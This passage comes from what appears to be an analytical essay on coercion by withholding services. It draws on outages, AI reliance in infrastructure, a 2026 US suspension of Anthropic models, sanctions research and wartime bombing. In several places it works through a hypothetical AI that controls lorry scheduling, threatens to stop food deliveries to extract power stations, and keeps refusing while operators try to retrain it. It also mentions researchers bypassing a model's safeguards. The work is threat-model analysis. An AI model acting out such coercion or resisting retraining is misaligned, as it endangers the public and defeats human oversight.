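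Rogers took about 14 of those 26 hours to identify the cause, partly because its engineers used the failed network to reach the equipment and to talk to each other. The company had to send staff to remote sites and give them SIM cards from its competitors. The same problem could arise in a deliberate cutoff if the people replacing the service depended on the controller for their own phones, passwords or payments. A plan to restore the service in five days might then take much longer.

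### Food

Food is the only one of the four that ordinary households keep in stock, so stopping deliveries takes longer to cause harm than a blackout does, and the target has more time to organise a replacement. But food in fridges and freezers spoils without electricity, and people cannot easily buy what is left in the shops if payments stop. If the AI in the example already controlled the power stations, it could reduce the region's food reserve before it stopped any lorries.

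In June 2025, UNFI, a large American grocery distributor, shut down some of its systems after discovering a cyberattack, which disrupted orders and deliveries. As in the invented case, food was still in the warehouses, but some shops ran short because the distributor could not process orders normally. Shoppers could go to stores with other suppliers, so the attack is better evidence of how quickly one company's customers notice a stoppage than of how a population would behave when its food ran out.

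Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, gives a better idea of a long disruption. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report on the danger of people losing control of AI systems, uses it as a benchmark for an AI that paralyses hospitals, ports and other infrastructure. The hurricane closed ports, severely disrupted health care and supply chains, and left Puerto Ricans without electricity for months. It did about $90 billion of damage, equal to 87% of the island's annual output, but much of that came from wind and water, and a cutoff of services would not cause that kind of damage. The case is useful mainly as evidence that replacing lost services can take months, even in a territory of a rich country.

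### Transport

When transport stops, travellers are affected immediately because they have no reserve. In the Iberian blackout, metro stations closed, airports ran at reduced capacity, and long-distance trains did not resume until the next day, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Hospitals kept running on generators. When freight stops, people can still use the stock at its destination, such as food in a shop, medicine in a pharmacy or diesel in a generator's tank, so harm appears first where they hold the least stock.

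Transport also affects how quickly other services recover. Rogers could repair its network only after its staff travelled to the equipment, and generators at phone masts need diesel deliveries in a long outage. Stopping power and transport together could therefore do more harm than the two cutoffs would separately, because each would delay the replacement of the other.

The CrowdStrike failure was a purely digital version of this problem. Aircraft were undamaged and crews were available, but airlines could not run their normal schedules without their computers. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the faulty update, yet technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. A service can therefore stay down after its supplier has corrected the fault, so a coercive controller that promises to end the harm as soon as the target complies may be unable to do so.

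Harm can also continue after every service has been restored. Texas's refineries and petrochemical plants produced half as much in February 2021 as in January, and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expected the supply chain effects to last until the end of the year.

### What lost electricity is worth

Economists often measure the harm from a blackout by the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) they wanted but did not get. Stix and colleagues used this measure to estimate the cost of a scenario in which AI systems that manage electricity demand cause severe blackouts. They assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per MWh.

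The EU and the United States together use about 6,571 million MWh a year, or 1,643 million in three months. The estimate is then:

- low: 5% of 1,643 million MWh ≈ 82 million MWh; × $10,000 ≈ $0.82 trillion
- high: 15% of 1,643 million MWh ≈ 246 million MWh; × $15,000 ≈ $3.69 trillion

The midpoint is about $2.26 trillion. The Playbook misprints the low figure as $0.82 billion but uses the correct figure to calculate the midpoint.

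The prices per MWh come from Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey of 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses in the service area of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Households said whether they would pay for protection against various outages, and businesses estimated what the outages would cost them.

| Length of outage | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All customers |
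|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,000 | $667,000 | $22,700 | $35,700 |
| 8 hours | $1,400 | $196,000 | $6,500 | $10,400 |
| 16 hours | $1,100 | $239,000 | $9,500 | $13,600 |

The values are rounded and give dollars per MWh for an outage without warning. With warning they were lower for every group.

Stix and colleagues took their range from the values for 8- and 16-hour outages, but a three-month outage is a different kind of event. Brattle also estimated values for one and three days, but warned against using them directly to plan for long outages, because the kinds of cost change and few respondents have lived through one. The Texas failure allows a rough check of prices based on short outages. Grid operators there cut off at most 20,000 megawatts for nearly three days, or no more than 1.44 million MWh. At about $13,600 per MWh, the loss would be just under $20 billion. Dallas Fed analysts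 put the actual loss to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. The comparison is not exact, because fallen power lines also caused some of the outages, but prices based on short outages probably miss much of the harm from long ones.

Even an accurate total would not show how much pressure a government was under. If 5% of demand went unmet for three months, everyone could lose power for 72 minutes a day, or one person in twenty could have none the whole time. People could plan around the daily cuts, while the long blackout might empty towns. Yet at the one-hour price in Brattle's survey, the daily cuts would cost about $2.9 trillion, more than three times the Playbook's low estimate.

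Losses measured in money are a particularly poor guide to what households would give up. In a 16-hour outage, a lost MWh is valued at more than 200 times as much for a small business as for a home, partly because small businesses use little electricity, so even a moderate loss is large per MWh. But the household figure also depends on what people can afford. A poor family in a freezing house might be desperate for its government to give in and still add very little to the total estimated loss.

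The value of lost load is at best a rough measure of h, the harm from a cutoff, in the inequality c < (p − q) × h. It does not measure c, what the target would give up by meeting the controller's demand, or whether the target believes the threat and the promise. A government might accept a loss of $2 trillion rather than hand over its power stations for good, yet meet a small demand to avoid a loss of $2 billion.

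A government deciding whether to concede should ignore what it has already lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cutoff costs a country $10 billion a day and that its engineers expect to restore the service after five days. On the first morning, complying could save $50 billion. By the fourth morning, the country has lost $30 billion and complying could save only $20 billion, so the government has less reason to give in than when the cutoff began. If the engineers then find that they need another month, complying could save more than $300 billion.

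## How much of these services AI runs in 2026

In the food-delivery case, only the AI can still schedule the lorries. Real utilities, banks and distributors use a lot of AI in 2026, but most documented uses help people run a service without replacing their ability to run it.

### Four degrees of reliance

How much of a service a controller can withhold depends on how much would remain if the AI stopped. Losing the same scheduling system could leave a region with much of its service or almost none.

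| Degree of reliance | What the scheduling AI does | What is left if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests routes to dispatchers, who write the schedules | Nearly all deliveries, less efficiently planned |
| Approval | Writes schedules that a dispatcher has to accept | Most deliveries, if dispatchers can still write schedules |
| Override | Sends schedules straight to drivers, but a dispatcher can change them | Whatever the remaining dispatchers can handle |
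| Dependence | Schedules far more lorries than the available people could | A small fraction of deliveries |

Whoever controls an AI that only advises has little leverage, because stopping it would do little more than waste fuel and inconvenience the dispatchers. The leverage becomes substantial when the AI acts alone, because the people who used to do the work move to other jobs or forget how.

People who can override an AI may still be unable to manage without it. In an invented example, an AI plans 3,000 lorry trips a day and a human dispatcher can plan 40. Ten dispatchers could correct any trip that the AI got wrong, but without it they could plan only 400 trips a day, or 13% of the total.

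Formal approval can also hide how much a service depends on AI. If the hauliers kept two dispatchers to approve those 3,000 trips, each would have about 19 seconds per trip in an eight-hour shift. A person would have approved every schedule, but the region would be no better prepared for a cutoff than if nobody had.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of human oversight for AI built into physical machinery. It matches them to infrastructure sectors by the complexity of the task, its risk and the severity of a potential failure. The paper argues for limits on autonomy because AI systems cope well with the kinds of uncertainty in their training data but struggle with crises and failures that spread from one system to another. If this is right, operators should keep their manual skills even where the AI does better under normal conditions.

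### Power, payments and food

The think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Load-Bearing*, a broad study of AI in American infrastructure, on 3 December 2026. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure, including the energy grid, transport safety and communications networks. They argue that adoption is happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing, and compare it to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

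The study also predicts that AI will gradually displace human workers, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. People would move from taking AI's advice towards depending on it. But this is a forecast, and the study's remedies assume that reversing course is still practical.

In electricity, most of the AI uses that companies describe are advisory. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of reporting by the trade publication Utility Dive, lists forecasting demand and weather, and managing trees near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment that may be about to fail. The New York Power Authority uses it to find overgrown vegetation in drone footage. If these systems stopped, customers would still have power, but engineers would find some faults later.

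Two other uses on the list come closer to control. Demand response cuts customers' consumption when supply is tight, and aggregation coordinates many small sources such as home batteries. Software may switch thousands of devices too quickly for a person to approve each action. But grid operators can still call on large power stations and, as a last resort, cut off some customers. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, a commentary, describes utilities using AI to optimise load balancing, but that phrase could mean anything from displaying a forecast to directly controlling generators.

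Regulators don't know everywhere utilities use AI either. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, citing the risks of a "growing dependency". Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This gives utilities a reason not to hand over control, but poor records would also make it harder to take back tasks they have already handed over.

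Much of the automation in these services is older than today's AI. A conventional optimisation program might choose the cheapest combination of power stations to meet tomorrow's demand, or the shortest set of routes for a fleet of lorries. Its programmers specify the goal and constraints, and it searches for the best answer. Utilities' forecasting systems often use deep learning, which finds patterns in past data. Neither kind of program can make demands of a government, although the company that owns it can.

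A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, could write such a message. An agent, which is usually a language model with access to tools such as email or dispatch software, could also act on the threat. A human controller could use any of these technologies to coerce a region, but an AI controller would have to be something like an agent. Utility Dive's editor says that utilities already use deep learning and that language models are still becoming more deeply integrated into their software.

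The best-documented use of AI in payments is fraud detection. When a customer taps a card, ordinary software checks the account and passes messages between banks, while a fraud model may estimate whether the payment is genuine. A bank can let the model block a payment without human approval, and staff can release it afterwards. If the model stopped, the bank could fall back on simple rules, such as a limit on unusual purchases, and accept more fraud and more wrongly blocked payments. That would be expensive, but most people could still buy food.

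Pendleton and colleagues similarly write that a failed AI model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water. This slightly understates the risk at banks, because a model authorized to block payments could block a great many of them. The bank can protect itself by revoking that authority.

The evidence is thinnest for food. Pendleton and colleagues list real-time supply chain analytics among AI's visible benefits, which suggests that AI is used more for advice than for control. The shops that ran short after the cyberattack on the distributor UNFI depended on its computers, whether or not any AI was involved. Their shortages therefore don't show that an AI was in a position to withhold food.

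Driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities, are the clearest example of a service that cannot run without AI. If the driving software stops, so does the fleet. But whoever controls the fleet would have little leverage over the city, because passengers could take a bus or an ordinary taxi. Cities depend more on lorries because they have no other way to move most of their food, but nearly all lorries still have a driver in the cab.

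### What adoption figures leave out

*Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, announced in October 2026, in which 86% of UK financial firms reported using AI. This figure measures how common AI use is, but a firm that uses AI to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to block payments.

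Broad definitions add to the problem. New York's regulator counts as AI any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. That is sensible for an inventory meant to be complete, but it puts a demand-forecasting tool and an autonomous agent in the same category.

An AI can also have a lot of control where adoption is low. Imagine 100 banks that all settle their payments through one clearing house. If 86 banks use AI to draft letters and the clearing house uses none, adoption across these 101 organisations is about 85%, but no AI can stop a payment. If only the clearing house uses AI, and hands its operations to it, adoption is about 1% and that AI can stop every payment. Measuring leverage would require asking who can override the system, how many staff could do the work without it, and when they last tried.

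### A few suppliers

Firms that rely only moderately on AI may still rely on the same AI, just as several competing airlines relied on CrowdStrike. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that only a few companies build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. A weakness in one model can therefore spread to every product built on it.

The physical equipment is also concentrated in a few countries. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, that the United States has 75% of global AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%.

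How much this matters depends on how long a customer needs to switch providers. Internet Policy Review describes the failure of UKCloud, which supplied computing services to British public bodies. A court ordered its liquidation in October 2022. The government provided £20 million of working capital to keep the services running, and by February 2023 the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption. Switching took about four months even though nobody obstructed it. Replacing a proprietary AI service could be harder, because exporting the data may not preserve what the model does with it, and the customer may need to test the new service before relying on it.

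### The interruption of June 2026

In June 2026 customers around the world lost access to two of the most advanced AI models for nearly three weeks because of a US government order. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export control directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic.

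The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It argued that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling the product, and it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for what it called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

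It is hard to call this coercion of the foreign users, because the government made no demand that they could meet to end the ban. The case for calling it coercion of Anthropic is stronger, because the company changed its safeguards, promised the government early access to future models for testing, and regained its market. But Anthropic says those promises partly continued existing work, and the government's stated aim was security.

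The interruption also did little to test how dependent customers were. The models had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have rebuilt an essential service around them, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A sudden ban on every American model would have tested that dependence much more severely.

Foreign governments still took the shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model seriously. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described the shutdown as the first time Washington had effectively used its "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI.

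G7 leaders discussed AI in Evian, France, on 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). DW quotes him as warning that Europeans would not buy the companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". He also promised more money for French AI and explored with other leaders and technology executives whether "trusted partners" could get access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

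Macron's warning was a threat to withhold European business in return. It would have more force if Europe had another supplier, but Europe has less than 5% of the infrastructure and would need years to build its own. Chinese models are a quicker substitute. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that these models can spread without beating American ones, as long as they are useful and available, and that Washington's improvised decisions on access are hurting American exports.

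Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, called for access to be "broad and inclusive". News reports presented this alongside reactions to the ban, but the speech published on his official website, PMINDIA, does not mention the order or the danger of a switch-off. Modi argued that democracies need advanced models to protect their critical information infrastructure against cyber threats.

### Who can stop an AI service

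The developer has the most direct control over a model, at least when the model runs on computers the developer manages. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after receiving one letter. A developer has much less power over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files and run it on their own machines.

The cloud companies that host a model can also stop providing it. Anthropic's customers can reach its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had to arrange Fable 5's return to those platforms separately from its return to Anthropic's own. The host may in turn depend on a data-centre owner and that owner's lenders. Internet Policy Review notes that if one of these firms defaults, the lenders can influence whether a service continues, even though its users have no contract with them.

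A government can order any company within its jurisdiction to stop. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the United States also used this power informally, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Members of Congress have proposed going further. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July that would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling AI agents.

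The model has the least power of the four. It can refuse a request, but the operator can send the request to another model. Anthropic already does something like this when Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request and it is passed to the older Opus 4.8. A refusal would stop a whole service only if every other available model also refused or couldn't do the work.

### What an AI would need to make the threat itself

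Current agents can write a demand and operate software, and the AI in the food-delivery case would not need to do either much better. It would need to control a service that people could no longer run without it, and power, payments and food distribution do not appear to depend on AI to that extent yet. If many copies of the AI shared the scheduling, they would also have to stop working at the same time and keep refusing while their operators tried to retrain them.

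Once a region depends completely on an AI to schedule its lorries, shutting the AI down stops the lorries, which is what the AI has threatened to do. The AI might therefore not need to disable its off switch. The switch helps the government only if something else can take over the schedules. The simplest replacement would be last year's version of the same system. If the developer had kept a copy, and that version did not share the new one's goals, the lorries could be moving again by Friday evening.

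## What economic sanctions and embargoes achieve

An economic sanction is a restriction on trade or finance that one or more governments, known as senders, use to try to change another government's policy. An embargo is a ban on some or all trade with the target. Countries under sanctions look for other suppliers and often find them. Sanctions are the best-recorded form of coercion by withholding, with more than a thousand cases since 1945, but researchers have disagreed for decades about how often they work.

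### From lost trade to a concession

A sanction works only if the target loses trade, the loss hurts its economy, the economic harm puts pressure on its rulers, and the rulers give up the disputed policy. According to the political scientist Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the rulers under pressure may decide for themselves that the policy is not worth the harm, or their people may overthrow them or force them to concede. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, expected pressure from the people in February 2019, when he said that things were much worse for Iranians and that this would lead them to "rise up and change the behavior of the regime", according to CEPR's *the human consequences of economic sanctions*.

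Sanctions often do limited economic harm because the target replaces the lost trade. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimated that sanctions cut Iran's trade with the countries imposing them by about 55%. Yet their economic model predicted that lifting the sanctions would raise Iranian incomes by only about 4.2%, because Iran had moved so much of its trade elsewhere, especially to China.

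Russia did something similar after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), introducing a later release of the same database, found that the new sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the senders by about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. They also found that trading with India, China and Turkey became cheaper for Russia. They think this could have offset the damage from the sanctions, or even left Russia better off, though they advise caution with wartime trade data.

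Companies do most of the adjusting to sanctions. If a government bans $3 million of trade a year, the target may lose less than that, because its firms find new customers, change products or smuggle. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) suggests that the cost of a sanction may be closer to a one-time expense than a recurring one. Once the firms have paid it, their government has little to gain by conceding.

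Research highlighted in Conversable Economist's *economics of trade sanctions* (2025) found that sanctions have large and often long-lasting effects on their targets. A factory that closes for lack of parts may leave a town poorer for decades, and it will not reopen just because the government gives in.

Where the economic pain does last, it may not turn people against their rulers. Pape argued that nationalism makes people willing to suffer a great deal for what they see as the nation's interests, and that foreign pressure usually makes even unpopular rulers look more legitimate. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues that American sanctions have generally failed against adversaries such as Cuba and North Korea because their rulers fear further demands, and that sanctions on allies are far more successful.

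Rulers can also shift the harm of sanctions onto other people. In Rhodesia, where a white minority held power, sanctions lowered the incomes of black people while the living standards of white people rose. Skilled workers were scarcer than unskilled ones, so they could protect their wages better, and the government needed their support. An interviewee in the NZ Herald said that business owners in Iraq and Myanmar depended on the state, so when sanctions hurt them, they asked the regime for favours instead of pressing it to change.

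### Forty successes or five

The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott made the first large count of sanctions. The 1990 edition of their study covered 115 cases that began between 1914 and 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. Forty cases, about a third, met this standard, which made sanctions look like a reasonable alternative to war.

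Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation for the concession was more convincing.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Guerrilla war ended white rule in Rhodesia |
| The target did not make the concession | 8 | Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but carried on |
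| Not an economic sanction | 6 | The United States and Chile were arguing over the price of copper |
| Indeterminate | 3 | South Africa strangled Lesotho's economy while also raiding it |
| Sanctions worked | 5 | Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem |

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The original study counted League of Nations sanctions against Greece in 1925 as a success, but the League had rejected sanctions and sent warships instead. The study also counted the suspension of some American aid to South Vietnam in 1963 as a success, but the suspension was minor compared with American officials telling generals that the United States would support a new government. The generals then overthrew and killed President Diem.

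Other corrections depend on judgement. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 under American financial pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat. Pape credits the Soviet threat, while many historians give more weight to the American pressure on the pound. Pape also looked for false successes among the 40 but not for missed successes among the other 75, so his check could only lower the total.

Elliott replied that Pape had misunderstood the purpose of the study, which was to find out whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Elliott's question is the useful one for a government deciding whether to add sanctions to a military threat, but Pape's is more useful for judging whether a controller with no army could get its way. The five successes he counted are weak evidence that it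 could. In one, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, and in another, El Salvador agreed to keep three convicted murderers in prison. Pape doubted that either government had wanted to do anything else.

The political scientist David Baldwin objected to judging sanctions by their success rate, arguing in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that a government also needs to know what it would lose by imposing them and how its other options compare. A sanction with a 10% chance of success may be a better choice than a war with a 60% chance if the government would lose a hundred times as much in the war. By the same reasoning, an AI that could stop the lorries and lose almost nothing might threaten to do so even if it expected the government to refuse.

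Pape also tested whether targets that suffer greater economic losses are more likely to concede. He first removed 30 cases that he thought did not belong in the data, such as trade disputes and duplicates. Of the remaining 85 targets, only eight had lost 4.6% or more of their national output. Sanctions succeeded against one of the eight, Nepal, and the result was indeterminate for another, Lesotho. These two countries had the smallest losses of the eight. Pape found no statistically significant relationship between economic loss and success, but with so few successes, a real relationship would have been very hard to detect.

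His most striking example was Iraq, which lost 48% of its output for more than five years without giving way. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, so it had met an important part of the demand. American officials had also said that sanctions would stay for as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power, which gave him little reason to believe that further concessions would end them.

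### Threats that worked before any sanction

A target that expects to give in under sanctions can avoid the damage by giving in when threatened. The targets that remain are more stubborn or doubt that the sender will act. A study that counts only imposed sanctions therefore leaves out the cases in which the threat was enough.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents the TIES database, which covers threatened as well as imposed sanctions. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat. If success means that the target gave in at least partly, 27.2% of all cases succeeded. Adding negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually gives something too, raises the figure to 40.8%. Both figures count cases with no known outcome as failures, and excluding those cases raises the rates to 37.5% and 56.3%.

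On the broader definition there were 576 successes, and 262 of them came before the sender had imposed anything. A study of imposed sanctions alone would therefore miss 45% of the successes. The 262 successes are 46% of the 567 cases that ended as threats, but that figure overstates how often threats work because it leaves out the threats that failed and led to sanctions.

Morgan and Kobayashi followed 625 threats through both stages, using the stricter definition of success.

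| Stage | Cases | Target gave in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender threatens sanctions | 625 | 134 | 21.4% |
| Sender imposes them after the threat fails | 285 | 93 | 32.6% |
| Both stages together | 625 | 227 | 36.3% |

Threats produced more of the successes, but imposed sanctions had the higher success rate. One reason may be that senders often bluffed. They dropped 206 of the 491 failed threats without imposing any sanctions, and the targets may have expected them to.

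TIES does not settle the argument with Pape. Nearly half of its cases are purely about trade, which he would have excluded. Its outcome codes also record whether a target gave in, but not whether sanctions were the reason. Military threats may also explain some of these successes.

The database has been more useful for finding out which sanctions do better. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) used an older release of TIES, covering 1971 to 2000, to run a regression with every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier researchers had proposed, 262,143 combinations in all. A factor that predicts success in only some combinations may owe its result to the researcher's choice of the other factors.

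Major or severe economic cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution both predicted success, for threats and for imposed sanctions, almost regardless of which other variables the model included. An alliance between sender and target had no consistent effect, although The National Interest's argument suggests it would help.

The finding on cost is better evidence than Pape's test because it rests on several hundred cases and includes the threats. But people coded the costs from news reports and history books, and they may have been more likely to rate a target's costs as severe if they knew it had given in. International institutions may help by closing off other suppliers, or they may avoid backing demands that are unlikely to succeed.

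### Success according to official statements

The Global Sanctions Data Base, which supplied the figures on Iran and Russia, is larger and more recent. It covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 but does not include threats. The researchers list up to three goals for each case and record whether the sender achieved each one fully, partly, through a negotiated settlement or not at all. They also record whether the sanction is still running. They rely on official statements or on confirmation in the international press.

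Koeze (2022) reports in *Boycotts, Not Bombs* that, in an earlier release of the database with about 1,100 cases, senders had fully achieved about 35% of their goals and at least partly achieved about half. Two of the database's creators told Koeze that such judgements are partly subjective. Relying on official statements may also inflate the figures, since governments that impose sanctions have an interest in saying they worked.

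Unlike the almost identical result that Pape attacked, the 35% counts goals rather than cases, so a sender that wanted three things and got one has a success rate of a third. Recent cases are also hard to score. Yalcin and colleagues note that governments seldom lift sanctions, so many cases from the past 20 years have no outcome yet.

### China's rare-earth controls in 2025

Most sanctions withhold things the target can buy elsewhere. China came closer to withholding something irreplaceable in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

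On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets made with them. Licences came slowly, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because of a shortage of the magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up the licences. In return, the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling China chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts.

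China announced much wider controls on 9 October, covering five more metals and some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping and they agreed to a truce instead. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. For a year, it also suspended port fees on Chinese ships and a rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans and act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. It kept the licensing system it had set up in April.

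This was a considerable but limited success for China. The United States had introduced every measure on that list earlier the same year, so China mostly restored part of what it had before. Pape would not have counted the episode as a sanction, because it was a trade dispute. China also had other forms of pressure, including its refusal to buy American soybeans.

In 2024 the United States imported less than $200 million of rare-earth metals and compounds, a tiny sum for an economy of its size. China's leverage came from the time it would take to replace the supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest in the mining company MP Materials, which planned a large new magnet factory, but the factory was not due to start up until 2028. When it and others like it are running, threatening to withhold rare earths will give China less leverage.

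### When there is no other supplier

Pape thought sanctions might work better against countries that depend completely on the sender for trade, and gave two examples. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, gave in to South African demands in 1983. After Nepal bought anti-aircraft guns from China, India partly closed the border in 1989. Thirteen months later the king surrendered power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence. Both countries lost about 5% of their output, much less than Rhodesia's 13%. But South African commandos were also raiding Lesotho, and the Nepalese king gave up power mainly because of a domestic movement for democracy.

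The statistics on dependence are not much clearer. Bapat and colleagues found that targets that traded heavily with the sender were somewhat more likely to give in to imposed sanctions, but not to threats. They measured dependence by the value of trade as a share of the target's economy, which would have missed dependence on rare earths. Databases may also miss cases of complete dependence, because a country might adjust its policies before anyone needs to threaten it. Pape suggested studying whether landlocked countries do this to suit powerful neighbours.

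A government that imposes sanctions has to make its own companies stop trading, and some of them will cheat, whereas an AI that ran a region's deliveries would only have to stop issuing schedules. The harm would also come much faster. Only eight of Pape's 85 targets lost as much as 4.6% of their output, and they lost it over months or years, while a region without deliveries could run short of food within a week. None of the success rates above comes from cases like that, so neither Pape's 6% nor the newer database's 35% is a sensible estimate of the AI's chances.

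The size of the demand would still matter. Three of Pape's five successes concerned an embassy or a few prisoners, and the United States gave up measures that were less than a year old. Giving up control of the power stations would be a far larger concession than any of these.

The regional government could still choose who suffered first, as Rhodesia's did. If its remaining dispatchers could plan 13% of the usual lorry trips by hand, it could reserve those trips for the police, the hospitals and its own supporters. The cabinet might then hold out for some time while other people went hungry.

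## Sieges, blockades and the bombing of civilians

Sieges, blockades and bombing campaigns are better evidence than sanctions of how people behave when food or heat runs out. Attackers have used them to deprive whole cities of food, power and shelter, sometimes for years, whereas most sanctions leave people poorer but still fed. Most of the governments described here either never gave in or did so only when they were losing a war anyway. Some besieged districts in Syria did accept terms, and their position was closer to that of the region without lorries.

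### From suffering to surrender

An attacker who punishes civilians usually assumes that cold, hungry or frightened people will press their government to accept the demand so that the harm stops, and that the government will give in to stay in power.

Attempts to coerce a government by making its civilians suffer can fail for several reasons. Fear and exhaustion can leave people unable to act politically, since someone who queues for bread half the day has little time to organise a protest. People may also blame the attacker and rally behind rulers they used to dislike. If they blame their rulers, the police may arrest anyone who complains. Even without repression, the people who suffer may have no vote or other means of influencing the decision. A government that does feel the pressure may still think that surrender would be worse, or that the attacker would continue even if it surrendered.

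### German morale under bombing

Allied bombing in the Second World War killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and made 7.5 million homeless, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the American government set up to study the results of its air war. The Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) is the fullest account of how Germans reacted. Its researchers interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 towns and cities in June and July 1945. These places had received anywhere from no bombs to almost 50,000 tons of them, so the researchers could compare morale at different levels of destruction. They also read captured letters and the Nazi regime's reports on public mood.

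Bombing made Germans frightened, fatalistic and apathetic. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of them thought the war was lost, although military defeats did more than bombing to convince them. They tended to be angry at the Nazis for starting the air war and failing to keep the bombers away, and they did not rally behind the regime. Losing utilities, especially local transport, did a lot to depress them.

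The biggest difference in morale was between unbombed towns and lightly bombed ones. The most heavily bombed towns were no more demoralised than towns of the same size that were bombed much less. The researchers thought the heaviest raids made people apathetic and easier for the regime to control. They also found that the most demoralised people tended to leave after the early raids, so the comparison probably understates how much heavy bombing lowered morale.

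Low morale had little effect on what people did. In 1944 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Most workers kept turning up, and productivity fell only somewhat. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. Germans interviewed by the Allies after the defeat had good reason to say that they had wanted peace all along. The finding that they kept working does not depend on these interviews, because factory records also showed it.

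### Hunger in Germany and Leningrad

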